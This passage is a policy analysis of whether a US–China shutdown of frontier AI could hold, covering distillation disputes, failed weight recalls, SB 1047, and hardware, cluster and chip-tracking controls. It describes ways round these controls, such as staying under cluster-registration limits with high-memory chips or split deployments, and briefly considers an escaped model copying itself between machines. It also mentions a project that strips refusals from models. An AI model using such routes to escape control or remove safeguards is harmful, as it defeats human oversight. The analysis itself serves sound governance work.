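The $20 doesn't include the researchers' time, the collection of the examples or any failed attempts. The test also had only thirty problems, and competition mathematics isn't dangerous. But the experiment doubled a model's score without a new large training run. A thousand examples are far too few to teach a model mathematics from nothing, so most of the ability must already have been in Qwen's weights, where a safety test in September 2024 would have missed it.

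If people keep finding better ways to use the surviving weights, a shutdown will become less effective over time, even if nobody releases a new model. In the earlier model of the governments' incentives, this means a rise in r, the share of the harm that models outside the deal would still cause. Governments that set a threshold by what open-weight models can do on the first day would therefore set it too high.

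The improvement might even speed up at first. Hugging Face reports that developers' interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average, since something newer usually replaces it. If new releases stopped, those developers might spend their time getting more out of the last good model. The gains would eventually run out, because a model's size and original training limit what anyone can get out of it, but nobody can yet predict where that limit lies.

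### Distillation, step by step

The *s1* researchers didn't have Gemini's weights. They had its answers, and those were enough to improve another company's model. Distillation on a commercial scale works in much the same way:

1. The developer collects a large number of questions and tasks that cover the skills it wants, such as fixing faults in software.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers. The most useful answers also show the steps that led to the result.
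3. It throws out the bad ones, for instance by running the code to see whether it works.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to produce the answers that remain.
5. It tests the student, finds out where it is still weak, and goes back to the teacher with more questions.

In the fourth step, the student reads a question x and predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the quantity

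L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the next token in the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student assigns to that token given the question and the answer so far. L is small when the student would have produced nearly the same answer as the teacher. After enough examples, the student also gives answers similar to the teacher's on questions new to both models.

Distillation passes on ability without the teacher's weights because training only has to adjust the student's own weights until it gives similar answers. The student doesn't have to copy the teacher's internal workings, and it can have a completely different size and design. Its training starts with answers that the teacher's developer may have spent years and a great deal of computing power learning how to produce.

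Distillation leaves no trace of its own in the student model's weights, so Bin Adil and Aamir's tool can't detect it. To prove that its model was distilled, a company has to rely on its records of who asked the model what. The student learns only what the questions cover, and it must already be capable enough to learn from the answers. A small or poorly trained model may imitate a strong model's style without matching its skill.

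### The accusations of 2026

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using model output to build rival models, and neither company sells its services in China.

In 2024, according to Just Security, Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. In February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this on an industrial scale, and Google reported similar attempts on Gemini. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April memorandum in which the White House made the same accusation. The State Department then told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments.

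The most detailed accusation came on 8 September, two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington. In a joint advisory, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory listed which American models each company had targeted and how the company disguised its requests. According to CyberScoop, the agencies wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy and involved billions of tokens across millions of exchanges. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

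China rejects the charge. Its embassy in Washington called the White House's claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported, and said Beijing attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar. Beijing also hit back the day after the September advisory, the Associated Press (2026) reported. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly offered a different defence, describing distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026).

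The two defences don't fit together very well, because one denies the conduct and the other excuses it. The denial is weaker. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found Chinese organisations using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. The excuse is stronger, since distillation is common and not in itself illegal. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, asks Congress to make clear that what it calls "distillation attacks" are illegal, which suggests that present law doesn't settle the matter. The essay makes a separate complaint about deception, saying that Chinese laboratories create thousands of fraudulent accounts to get round limits on access.

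### How much of China's progress it explains

Distillation has helped Chinese models catch up, but sources disagree about how much. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Dmitri Alperovitch, who co-founded the security company CrowdStrike, calls it "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress.

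How much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI progress affects who should pay for a remedy. If it is the main cause, American companies can protect their lead by guarding their services, and Chinese claims of technical skill look exaggerated. If it is a minor cause, the accusation mainly serves American developers who would like less competition. Anthropic has an obvious interest in blaming distillation, but its essay also lists talented Chinese researchers and access to American chips through smuggling and foreign data centres.

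Text from American models could account for a large share of a model's improvement even if it is a small share of the training data. Casper and colleagues note that developers train models on trillions of tokens, so a few billion from American models would be well under 1% of the total, but *s1* shows that a thousand good examples can double a score. The same experiment also supports the Chinese side of the argument, because it worked only on a base model that was already strong. Distilled answers seem to be very good at bringing out what a model has learned, but a developer still has to do the first stage of training with its own data and accelerators.

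Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability is hard to explain by direct copying, given Moonshot's filter, the limits on who could use Mythos 5 and the classifiers on Fable 5. Moonshot may have distilled general programming skill from American models and got the hacking ability as a by-product, or it may have developed most of that skill itself. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing two versions of a model, one trained on American models' answers and one trained without them, and no Chinese developer has published such a comparison for a frontier model.

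A distilled model keeps what it has learned even if it loses access to the model it learned from. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at detecting and blocking distillation. That is plausible for future models, which would have fewer new answers to learn from.

### What switching off the teacher would do

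Distillation needs a teacher model whose outputs can be collected, so it would stop as soon as the closed developers ended customer access, even if they continued internal use and kept the weights. A complete cutoff would also work better than trying to block Chinese users, because closing a service is much easier than stopping disguised customers. ExecutiveGov reports that, according to the September advisory, the companies send their requests by several routes, including cloud platforms.

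Pacing, by contrast, would probably shrink the gap if American companies slowed development but kept selling their existing models, because others could keep learning from those models. This helps explain why Amodei wants stronger action against distillation as part of any slowdown, and why Beijing thinks those terms would keep China behind.

The benefit of ending distillation depends on how much of open-weight developers' progress comes from it. Suppose that share is d, and that these developers have been improving about as fast as the closed ones. If closed models stop improving with a lead of g months and distillation ends, open-weight developers will need about g/(1 − d) months to catch up.

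| Share of progress due to distillation (d) | Time to close a 3-month gap | Time to close a 10-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 months | 10 months |
| 20% | About 4 months | 12.5 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 20 months |
| 80% | 15 months | 50 months |

These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured d. They show that a shutdown of closed services would be considerably more effective if Washington's view of distillation is right. If distillation is one factor among several, the shutdown gains a few extra months. Anthropic estimates in its essay that tighter chip controls and an end to distillation could together give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. That estimate assumes that American models keep improving, which they wouldn't do in a shutdown that also stopped training.

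The table may also be too optimistic, because some distillation could continue. Chinese companies presumably keep the answers they have already collected and can use them to train new models. They can also filter the old answers again with better tools, much as *s1* selected its 1,000 examples from a much larger collection. The best open-weight models can act as teachers too. Anyone with enough hardware could ask Kimi K3.1 Pro millions of questions and train a smaller or more specialised model on the answers, and no company would be able to notice. The new model could learn from Kimi only what Kimi can already do, so this would spread the existing level of ability to more models and cheaper hardware without necessarily raising it.

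## Withdrawing released weights and stopping further releases

Governments that wanted to stop people from using and building on Kimi K3.1 Pro could try to have its weights withdrawn. Nobody has attempted this with a frontier model on a government's orders. Developers and hosting sites have tried to withdraw other models since 2023, but people kept or restored copies in each well-documented case.

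### What happened when developers tried

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA only to researchers, whom it approved one at a time. Someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan in early March, CyberScoop reported, and people were soon sharing the files by torrent, which lets users download pieces of a file from one another instead of from a central site. On 20 March Meta (2023) sent a copyright notice to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, about a repository that helped people download the model. GitHub disabled that repository and its copies, 403 in all, but it had no control over the torrents. A counter-notice, preserved on GitHub (2023), argued that nobody could hold copyright in the weights because Meta had trained the model on public data. If courts accepted that argument, developers would need another legal ground for taking copies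 down.

Microsoft acted much faster with WizardLM-2, but still too late to stop copies from spreading. Its researchers published the weights of two versions on 15 April 2024, with WizardLM's post *Introducing WizardLM-2*, and withdrew them a few hours later because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* found that several people had downloaded the model by then and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. OctoAI, a company that ran models for paying customers, had launched it just as Microsoft withdrew it, and kept offering it under another name. Microsoft had released both versions under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants everyone a permanent right to copy and redistribute them, so the people who uploaded the model again had a good case that they were doing nothing wrong.

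The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a far larger audience. In December 2023 Stanford researchers reported that the image collection used to train it contained child sexual abuse material. They wanted legitimate sites to stop offering the model, so that it would survive only in "the darkest corners of the internet" (Fortune, 2023). Runway, which had published the model, removed it from Hugging Face in late August 2024 and called this a "planned deprecation", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Users had downloaded it more than 6 million times in the month before its removal, and another site, Civitai, still offered it along with hundreds of derivatives (IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?*, 2024). By 7 September a group of volunteers had put a copy back on Hugging Face.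 Their page, Hugging Face's *SD v1.5*, has since shown 2.36 million downloads.

A similar thing happened in 2025 with VibeVoice, a Microsoft model that can generate 90 minutes of conversation between four synthetic voices. Microsoft released it on 25 August. A notice in Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), dated 5 September, says the company withdrew the code after finding that people were misusing it. A log kept by users on GitHub (2025) dates both the removal and the first backup to 4 September, while Hugging Face's *vibevoice-models* dates the backup to 4 September and the removal to 5 September. On either account, the public was without a copy of the largest version for at most a day.

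Advance warning makes copying even easier. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced a ban on models designed to imitate real people and gave uploaders a short time before removing the models. Users spent that time organising an archive, and 404 Media later found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. If two governments announced a recall while they were still negotiating the details, they would give everyone the same opportunity to copy the weights.

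All five cases are fairly weak tests of what governments could do. Runway and Microsoft mostly removed their own pages, and nobody threatened to punish people who kept a copy. Legal threats work on identifiable people with reputations. In 2026 the Heretic project, which makes software for removing refusals from models, took down its altered versions of Meta's Llama after receiving a legal notice, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a summary of a Reddit post. But it also set up a mirror of its site in Germany and began working on ways to distribute models without depending on any one host.

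Unlike all of these attempts, a joint order could close the main public sources in both countries on the same day. China blocks Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* notes, so an American takedown on that site does not affect Chinese sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

### The arithmetic of recall

Suppose N people each hold a copy of a model, and each independently deletes it with probability p. The expected number of surviving copies is N(1 − p), and the chance that none survives is pᴺ. With 10,000 holders and a 99.9% chance that each deletes their copy, the expected number of surviving copies is ten, and the chance that none survives is about 1 in 22,000.

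| People holding a copy | Chance that each deletes it | Expected surviving copies | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99.9% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 10 | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 1 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 99.999% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.999% | 10 | About 1 in 22,000 |

No law achieves 99.99% compliance, so a popular model can't be completely recalled. The first row might apply to the largest models. They take up terabytes and few people have any use for the raw files, so the number of holders might be in the hundreds. Download counts don't show how many holders there are, because one automated system may download the same file thousands of times.

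The formula overstates the chance of a complete recall by treating each holder's decision to comply as random. If 9,990 of the 10,000 holders would always delete their copy and ten never would, the average compliance rate is still 99.9%, but the chance of a complete recall is zero. The ten are also likely to be the people governments worry about most, such as criminals, foreign intelligence agencies and activists who think everyone should have the model.

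It would also be hard to find everyone who has a copy. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), a paper on sexual images made with AI, notes that open-weight developers often ask users for contact details before a download. The developer can use these to list the people who downloaded the model from it, but not anyone they passed it on to. Meta had such a list for LLaMA, which became useless once someone on it, or someone who got the files from such a person, leaked them.

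A hidden copy can also become public again. If each of ten holders has a 5% chance of uploading the model in any given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 40% in the first year and 92% over five years. A recall would therefore require finding and removing new uploads indefinitely, as with pirated films.

### Hidden copies and public ones

Even if a complete recall is impossible, it might be worth making a dangerous model hard to get, as MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. He thinks banning open-weight models as a category would be a terrible idea, but wants governments to test them and outlaw those that fail. Most people get a model from a site like Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and an American ban can reach all of these companies. Outlawed models would go underground,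 but ordinary companies and users wouldn't look for them there, just as they don't look for stolen credit cards. He points out that governments already ban guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material, even though some people break those laws.

The reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, takes the opposite view. He argues that people share published weights around the world within minutes, so a US ban "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers" while bad actors abroad would still download the files.

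Whether MacCarthy or Peng is right depends on who would cause the harm. Suppose 1,000 people would try to use a model for a catastrophic attack if it were on a public site, and each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If a ban deters 950 of them and the other fifty still have the model, the chance falls to 5%. Now suppose instead that 950 of the 1,000 aren't competent enough to succeed, and the other fifty each have a 2% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 64% before the ban, and it stays at 64% afterwards if those fifty also know where to find a hidden copy.

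For the biggest models, the second version may be closer to the truth. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that the expertise and resources needed to run and fine-tune them concentrate the risk among well-resourced actors. Those actors are the least likely to give up if Hugging Face removes the weights. But this argument applies mainly to people who run the weights themselves. Someone with no hardware can pay a commercial host a few dollars to use Kimi, and a ban on hosting would stop that. A ban would also help more against harms that add up, such as fraud and routine hacking, than against a single disaster, since deterring 95% of ordinary fraudsters would prevent a lot of fraud.

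Another objection, from Gomes (2026) in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, is that restrictions may move use to places where nobody can supervise it. Companies and governments that lose legal access to a model may turn to informal copies, foreign providers or smuggled hardware, leaving the authorities knowing less than before. Gomes cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. He also cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips despite American export controls.

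This evidence is rather indirect. An employee who uses a forbidden chatbot risks a reprimand, and a chip smuggler makes a lot of money. We can't infer much from either about how a hospital or software company would decide whether to run an illegal model. Gomes also doesn't argue against all restrictions. He expects more users to stay where auditors can see them if governments offer a supervised alternative, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services. In a joint shutdown, the alternative could be an older model below the threshold. That would satisfy most businesses, but not people who wanted the banned model for its dangerous capabilities.

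MacCarthy agrees that copies outside American jurisdiction are the main weakness of a ban, and he proposes cooperating with China to address it. If both countries banned hosting the models, they would at least remove the cheapest legal ways to use them in the two largest AI markets. Private copies would remain, and what their holders could do with them would depend largely on the hardware they could get.

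### The July 2026 fight over Chinese models

The American government came close to trying a limited ban in the summer of 2026. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on 20 July that the success of Moonshot's Kimi K3 had revived a push inside the administration for what would amount to bans on foreign open-weight models. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese AI developers on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Officials had also discussed letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Zhang's *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cited Chinese experts who said restrictions would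 not halt China's progress.

American companies objected within days. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, urged Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It had 25 corporate signatories when Nvidia's Jensen Huang shared it that day (Lichtenberg, 2026). Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 by 2 August. The later signatories included OpenAI and Google, which mostly sell closed models, but Anthropic did not sign.

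The letter concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It still opposes a ban, arguing that open-weight models are cheaper for businesses, which can adapt them and avoid depending on one supplier. It also argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outside researchers can find faults in a model they can inspect. Its last argument is that relying on a few closed models creates a few points where everything can fail at once. The June suspension supports that argument, since a single government letter cut off every user of Fable.

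The security argument is more doubtful. Programmers who find a fault in open-source software can read the code, fix it and release an update. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, or force people to replace the copies they have. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, makes much the same criticism in *AI #179 Part 2*, and adds that the companies gave up nothing by signing the letter.

Most of the companies had a commercial interest in their position, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run on them, while Anthropic and OpenAI could lose customers to free alternatives just as both prepare to sell shares. OpenAI's signature is therefore a little surprising, but the letter didn't require it to publish anything.

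Some people accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its business. Dario Amodei denied this in a statement Anthropic published in late July. He wrote that the company had never advocated such a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thought banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not make anyone safer, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He was more worried about authoritarian governments building the most powerful models, whether or not they published the weights.

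Amodei disagreed with the letter's view of defence. He thinks broad access could help attackers more than defenders, especially in biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly while a vaccine campaign takes years. He wants a law requiring developers to test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Startups and universities with weaker models would be exempt.

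The two sides disagreed less than it seemed. Both opposed a general ban, and both accepted that nobody can take weights back after release. They differed over what developers should have to show before release. The letter asks for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", which could mean waiting until a model has hurt someone, when it would be too late to withdraw an open-weight model.

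Washington did very little. The administration's unpublished testing framework explicitly does not restrict open models once developers have released them, Axios reported in August. MacCarthy understands it to exclude open-weight models altogether, although the reported wording could still allow tests before release. By mid-October the government had not put the accused Chinese developers on the Entity List, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. In November officials were considering a much milder measure that would require American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models (The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*).

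Congress has concentrated on the government's own purchases. A House bill introduced on 1 October would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models, or software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's draft defence bill would place similar limits on the Pentagon, and extends to "derivative models" made from a restricted model by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. The Pentagon could enforce the rule against contractors who keep honest records, but would have difficulty catching those who don't, particularly if the model was distilled.

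### How SB 1047 handled copies

Two years earlier, California's legislature had to decide how a shutdown requirement should apply to open-weight models. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training such a model, developers would have had to build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown."

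Critics read an early draft as requiring a developer to switch off copies on other people's computers, which no open-weight developer could do. Wiener narrowed the definition, and in the final bill a full shutdown meant stopping the training of the model, the model itself and all its derivatives, but only those "controlled by a developer". A developer that had published its weights would have had to switch off only its own copies.

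The bill did hold developers partly responsible for what others might make from their models. Before release, they had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. A fine-tuned version counted as a derivative unless the person who made it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million, in which case that person became responsible for it as the developer of a new model. Almost all fine-tuning would have fallen below those thresholds. The *s1* experiment, for example, nearly doubled Qwen's score in mathematics with roughly a millionth of the threshold computation.

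SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines of customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. This would probably have been the more useful power for open-weight models, because a cloud company can switch off a copy running on its machines even after the developer has lost control of it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous.

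The AI Kill Switch Act of 2026 takes a similar approach to SB 1047's final definition. Mowshowitz points out that open-weight models "cannot have a kill switch", and that the bill in effect exempts them, partly because it applies only to copies a company hosts. The exemption reflects what a developer can realistically do after release, but it rewards companies for giving up control, because a developer that publishes its weights avoids the duty to maintain a shutdown system for every copy it doesn't run. Only a rule that applies before publication would remove that advantage.

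### Stopping the next release

The United States and China could agree to forbid developers from publishing the weights of any model above a set level of capability. This would be much easier to check than deletion, because each government would notice if a developer in the other country published a model. If both countries had stopped new releases on 1 August 2026, the best downloadable model in December would still have been Kimi K3, which scored less than half as well as the top American models in the British and American hacking assessment. Attackers would not have had GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro unless someone had stolen or leaked them.

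The simplest option is to stop all further releases. A looser rule would let developers publish models that had passed a test. Özcan and colleagues proposed a tiered system of this kind in 2025, in which developers could release a more capable model only with credible evidence that they had reduced its risks. The tests would be useful only if they included versions with the safeguards removed and left a margin for later improvement.

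Amodei and MacCarthy both want open and closed models to face the same requirements. Amodei adds that testing would have to be global, with the Chinese Communist Party's agreement, and thinks this may be possible because China has its own reasons to prevent biological attacks. MacCarthy suggests making safety tests a condition of selling any model in the United States, which would give American negotiators leverage. That would put pressure on Chinese developers that want American customers, but less on a developer content to publish its weights and earn its money at home.

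Beijing's official policy has been to encourage open models. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the State Council called for support for open-source AI, and Chinese developers have won users abroad largely by publishing their weights. Airbnb, for example, told Reuters that it runs the few Chinese models it uses only through approved American hosts, which it could not do if the developers kept the weights private. A ban on new releases would therefore hurt Chinese companies more than American ones, most of which earn their money from closed services.

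There are signs that China may restrict releases anyway. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues asked whether the government might limit them to protect its strategic interests. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, a separate 2026 article by MacCarthy, reports that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed. Some companies withhold weights for commercial reasons. Alibaba sold its largest model of 2025, Qwen3-Max, only as a service, but released smaller Qwen models for download. The Chinese embassy responded to the American disclosure plan in November by promising to protect Chinese businesses' rights, but made no commitment about future releases.

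If China's best models become closed, a joint shutdown will be easier in one way, because each model will again have an owner who can switch it off. Closing them would also leave Beijing with powerful models that outsiders couldn't examine, the danger that worries Amodei most.

American policy is moving toward more open-weight releases. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick met several developers in July to discuss how American open-weight models could catch up with China's, according to a post that Mowshowitz quotes. Meta plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, MacCarthy reports, and the American startup Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, with 501 billion weights, in October. A deal to stop new releases would require the United States to give up this effort while Chinese models remained the strongest available to download. American officials might accept the deal more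 readily if it allowed releases of models no more capable than Kimi K3.1 Pro, since these would add little to what people can already do.

Neither government could rely only on a ban on publishing weights. Meta didn't publish LLaMA's weights in 2023, but they became public within weeks because Meta had given them to too many people. A government could also arrange a "leak" and blame an employee or a hacker. The agreement would need rules on how developers store unreleased weights and how many people can copy them, and penalties that apply whether or not a release was deliberate.

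## Whether limits on computing hardware could contain the copies

A hidden copy of a model does nothing until someone loads it onto suitable hardware, which is the best answer to the claim that open-weight copies would defeat a shutdown. Nobody could find every copy, but the largest models need many expensive accelerators, and only a few companies make those. How well hardware limits would work depends on how much hardware a dangerous model needs and who could get it.

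### The memory calculation

A model runs quickly only if its weights sit in fast memory. The memory it needs, in bytes, is

M = N × b/8 + W

Here N is the number of weights, b is the number of bits per weight, and W is working memory, used mainly for the text the model is processing.

Kimi K3's file is about 1.56 terabytes, according to Thunder Compute, a company that rents out accelerators. Holding it in memory takes 20 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each, such as Nvidia's H100, or 9 with 192 gigabytes each, and running the model takes additional working memory. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026), and SemiAnalysis lists its format as four-bit, which would come to 1.4 terabytes. The file is probably larger because four-bit formats also store scaling factors and some weights keep more bits.

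H100s usually come in servers of eight, so in practice someone would use three servers. Their 24 chips have 1.92 terabytes of memory, which leaves about 360 gigabytes for working memory. The chips would have cost roughly $750,000 in 2025. A single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips is also enough, according to the guide *Kimi K3* from Vast.ai, a marketplace that rents out such servers on demand. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the stronger successor, needs about the same hardware if it is the same size.

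A model with 27 billion weights takes up 13.5 gigabytes when each weight is stored in four bits. Even with the extra memory needed to run it, it fits on a good laptop or a gaming graphics card. Today's models of that size are much less capable than Kimi K3, but nobody could control the hardware they run on.

Even Kimi K3 can run slowly without a rack of accelerators. It has 896 main groups of weights, called experts, and uses only 16 of them for each token. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a user's post on Hugging Face, suggests keeping most of the model in the ordinary memory of a second-hand server with two processors. If nearly all the weights are in the experts, each token requires reading about 50 billion weights, or 25 gigabytes. Such a server can read at most about 400 gigabytes a second, so it could produce no more than 16 tokens a second, and probably far fewer.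 This is too slow for a business with many customers, but one person could leave it running overnight.

### One copy or thousands

A single copy can serve many users at once, because one pass through the weights can produce the next token for many conversations. OpenAI's fleet gives a rough idea of how many. The company had about a billion users at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If half of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents served them, there was one for every 1,200 people. At that ratio, three H100 servers could serve about 28,000 people. The number for Kimi K3 would probably be lower, since many of OpenAI's users ask smaller models short questions.

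Some dangers need only one copy of a model. Someone who wants help making a biological weapon needs a series of long conversations, and the laboratory work is likely to take far longer than the computing. Kimi K3.1 Pro's attacks in the British tests cost $42, which suggests that a single break-in doesn't need many chips either.

Other dangers grow with the number of chips. A gang that wants to defraud millions of people, or attack thousands of companies before they can install a fix, has to run many sessions of a model at once. So does a government that wants thousands of AI agents to do research. An escaped model that copied itself from machine to machine would need terabytes of fast memory for each copy, and few of the computers it could hijack today have that much.

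If controls put 99% of the world's accelerators out of an attacker's reach, the remaining 1% would be about 200,000 H100-equivalents, based on the stock at the end of 2025. That is enough to run some 8,000 copies of Kimi K3. Mass fraud and secret research would become much harder, but someone who needed only one copy would need access to just a small fraction of the remaining hardware.

### Registering clusters

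Scher and colleagues would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. This unit measures arithmetic speed, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft on the If Anyone Builds It book website, uses the same limit and explains which chips to count together. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on the same jobs. Owners could keep smaller sets unmonitored as long as they didn't combine them or move them to avoid inspectors.

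This register exists only in drafts, but governments could fill in most of it quickly. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Small clusters would be harder to register. The table applies the draft's formula, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation.

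| Hardware that could hold Kimi K3 | Total memory | H100-equivalents | Over the limit of 16? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Nvidia H100s | 1.9 TB | 24 | Yes |
| 8 Nvidia B300s | 2.3 TB | About 27 | Yes |
| 16 Huawei Ascend 950PRs | 2.0 TB | About 8 | No |
| 16 Nvidia DGX Spark desktop computers | 2.0 TB | About 2 | No |

The limit would cover anyone running Kimi K3 on Nvidia's data-centre chips, but not someone using slower chips with plenty of memory. Huawei's 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory and about half an H100's speed, so an owner could keep 31 of them unregistered, which together would have enough memory for two copies of the model. A commenter in *Deploy guide & hardware requirements for Kimi-K3*, a discussion on Hugging Face, suggests running the model on desktop computers and calls this the most cost-effective way to run it.

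The gap exists because the drafts are mainly designed to stop training, which needs speed, whereas running a large model mostly needs memory. Negotiators could narrow it by also requiring registration of any set of AI chips with more than, say, one terabyte of memory. It wouldn't make sense to extend that rule to ordinary servers, since many businesses have databases that need that much memory.

Owners could also split a model between several buildings. When machines run a model in stages, each passes on only a small amount of data per token, which an ordinary internet connection can carry. The draft's rule on chips working on the same jobs would cover this if the chips together exceeded the limit, but inspectors would have trouble detecting it.

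### Checking who rents chips

Someone who can't afford a server can rent one by the hour. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent commercially. If cloud companies had to verify their customers' identities, they could refuse people on a blacklist and help police trace an attack.

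The United States has part of such a system. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the day of the Shenzhen summit, requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), says the aim is to stop companies from getting round chip controls by renting computers in third countries. A note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that the rule also depends on where a customer's ultimate parent company is based. Cloud companies will therefore have to find out who owns their larger customers.

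The rule would do little to contain copies of Kimi. It targets Chinese companies that need a lot of computing, and using eight chips for an afternoon would hardly count as significant. It doesn't cover American or German criminals. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs a general "Know Your Customer" scheme, like the one banks use, to enforce its existing controls.

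Even under a general scheme, the cloud company would know who the customer is, but not what the customer is running. The scheme would deter amateurs and hinder known criminals, but a front company with valid documents could still pass the identity check. China would also need to participate, because customers turned away by Amazon could otherwise try Alibaba or Huawei. Smaller providers elsewhere would need to join too.

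### Tracking where chips are

Location tracking is much closer to becoming law. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require exporters to make sure advanced chips stay where they are supposed to be. The options include inspections, companies' own declarations and "pings", in which a chip answers a message from a server at a known location.

A ping shows the maximum distance to a chip, because the signal has to travel there and back through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the reply takes t seconds, the chip is at most 100,000 × t kilometres away, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts it within 1,000 kilometres. A smuggler can make the chip look further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer. This is precise enough to show that a chip meant to be in Texas is not in Shanghai, but not to identify the building it is in.

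The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether chip tracking is practical. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor with a doctorate in physics, says Nvidia's staff told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. Other evidence supports Foster's account. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports a demonstration of the timing method on H100s, and Nvidia announced in December 2025 that it had technology that could meet some of the bill's requirements.

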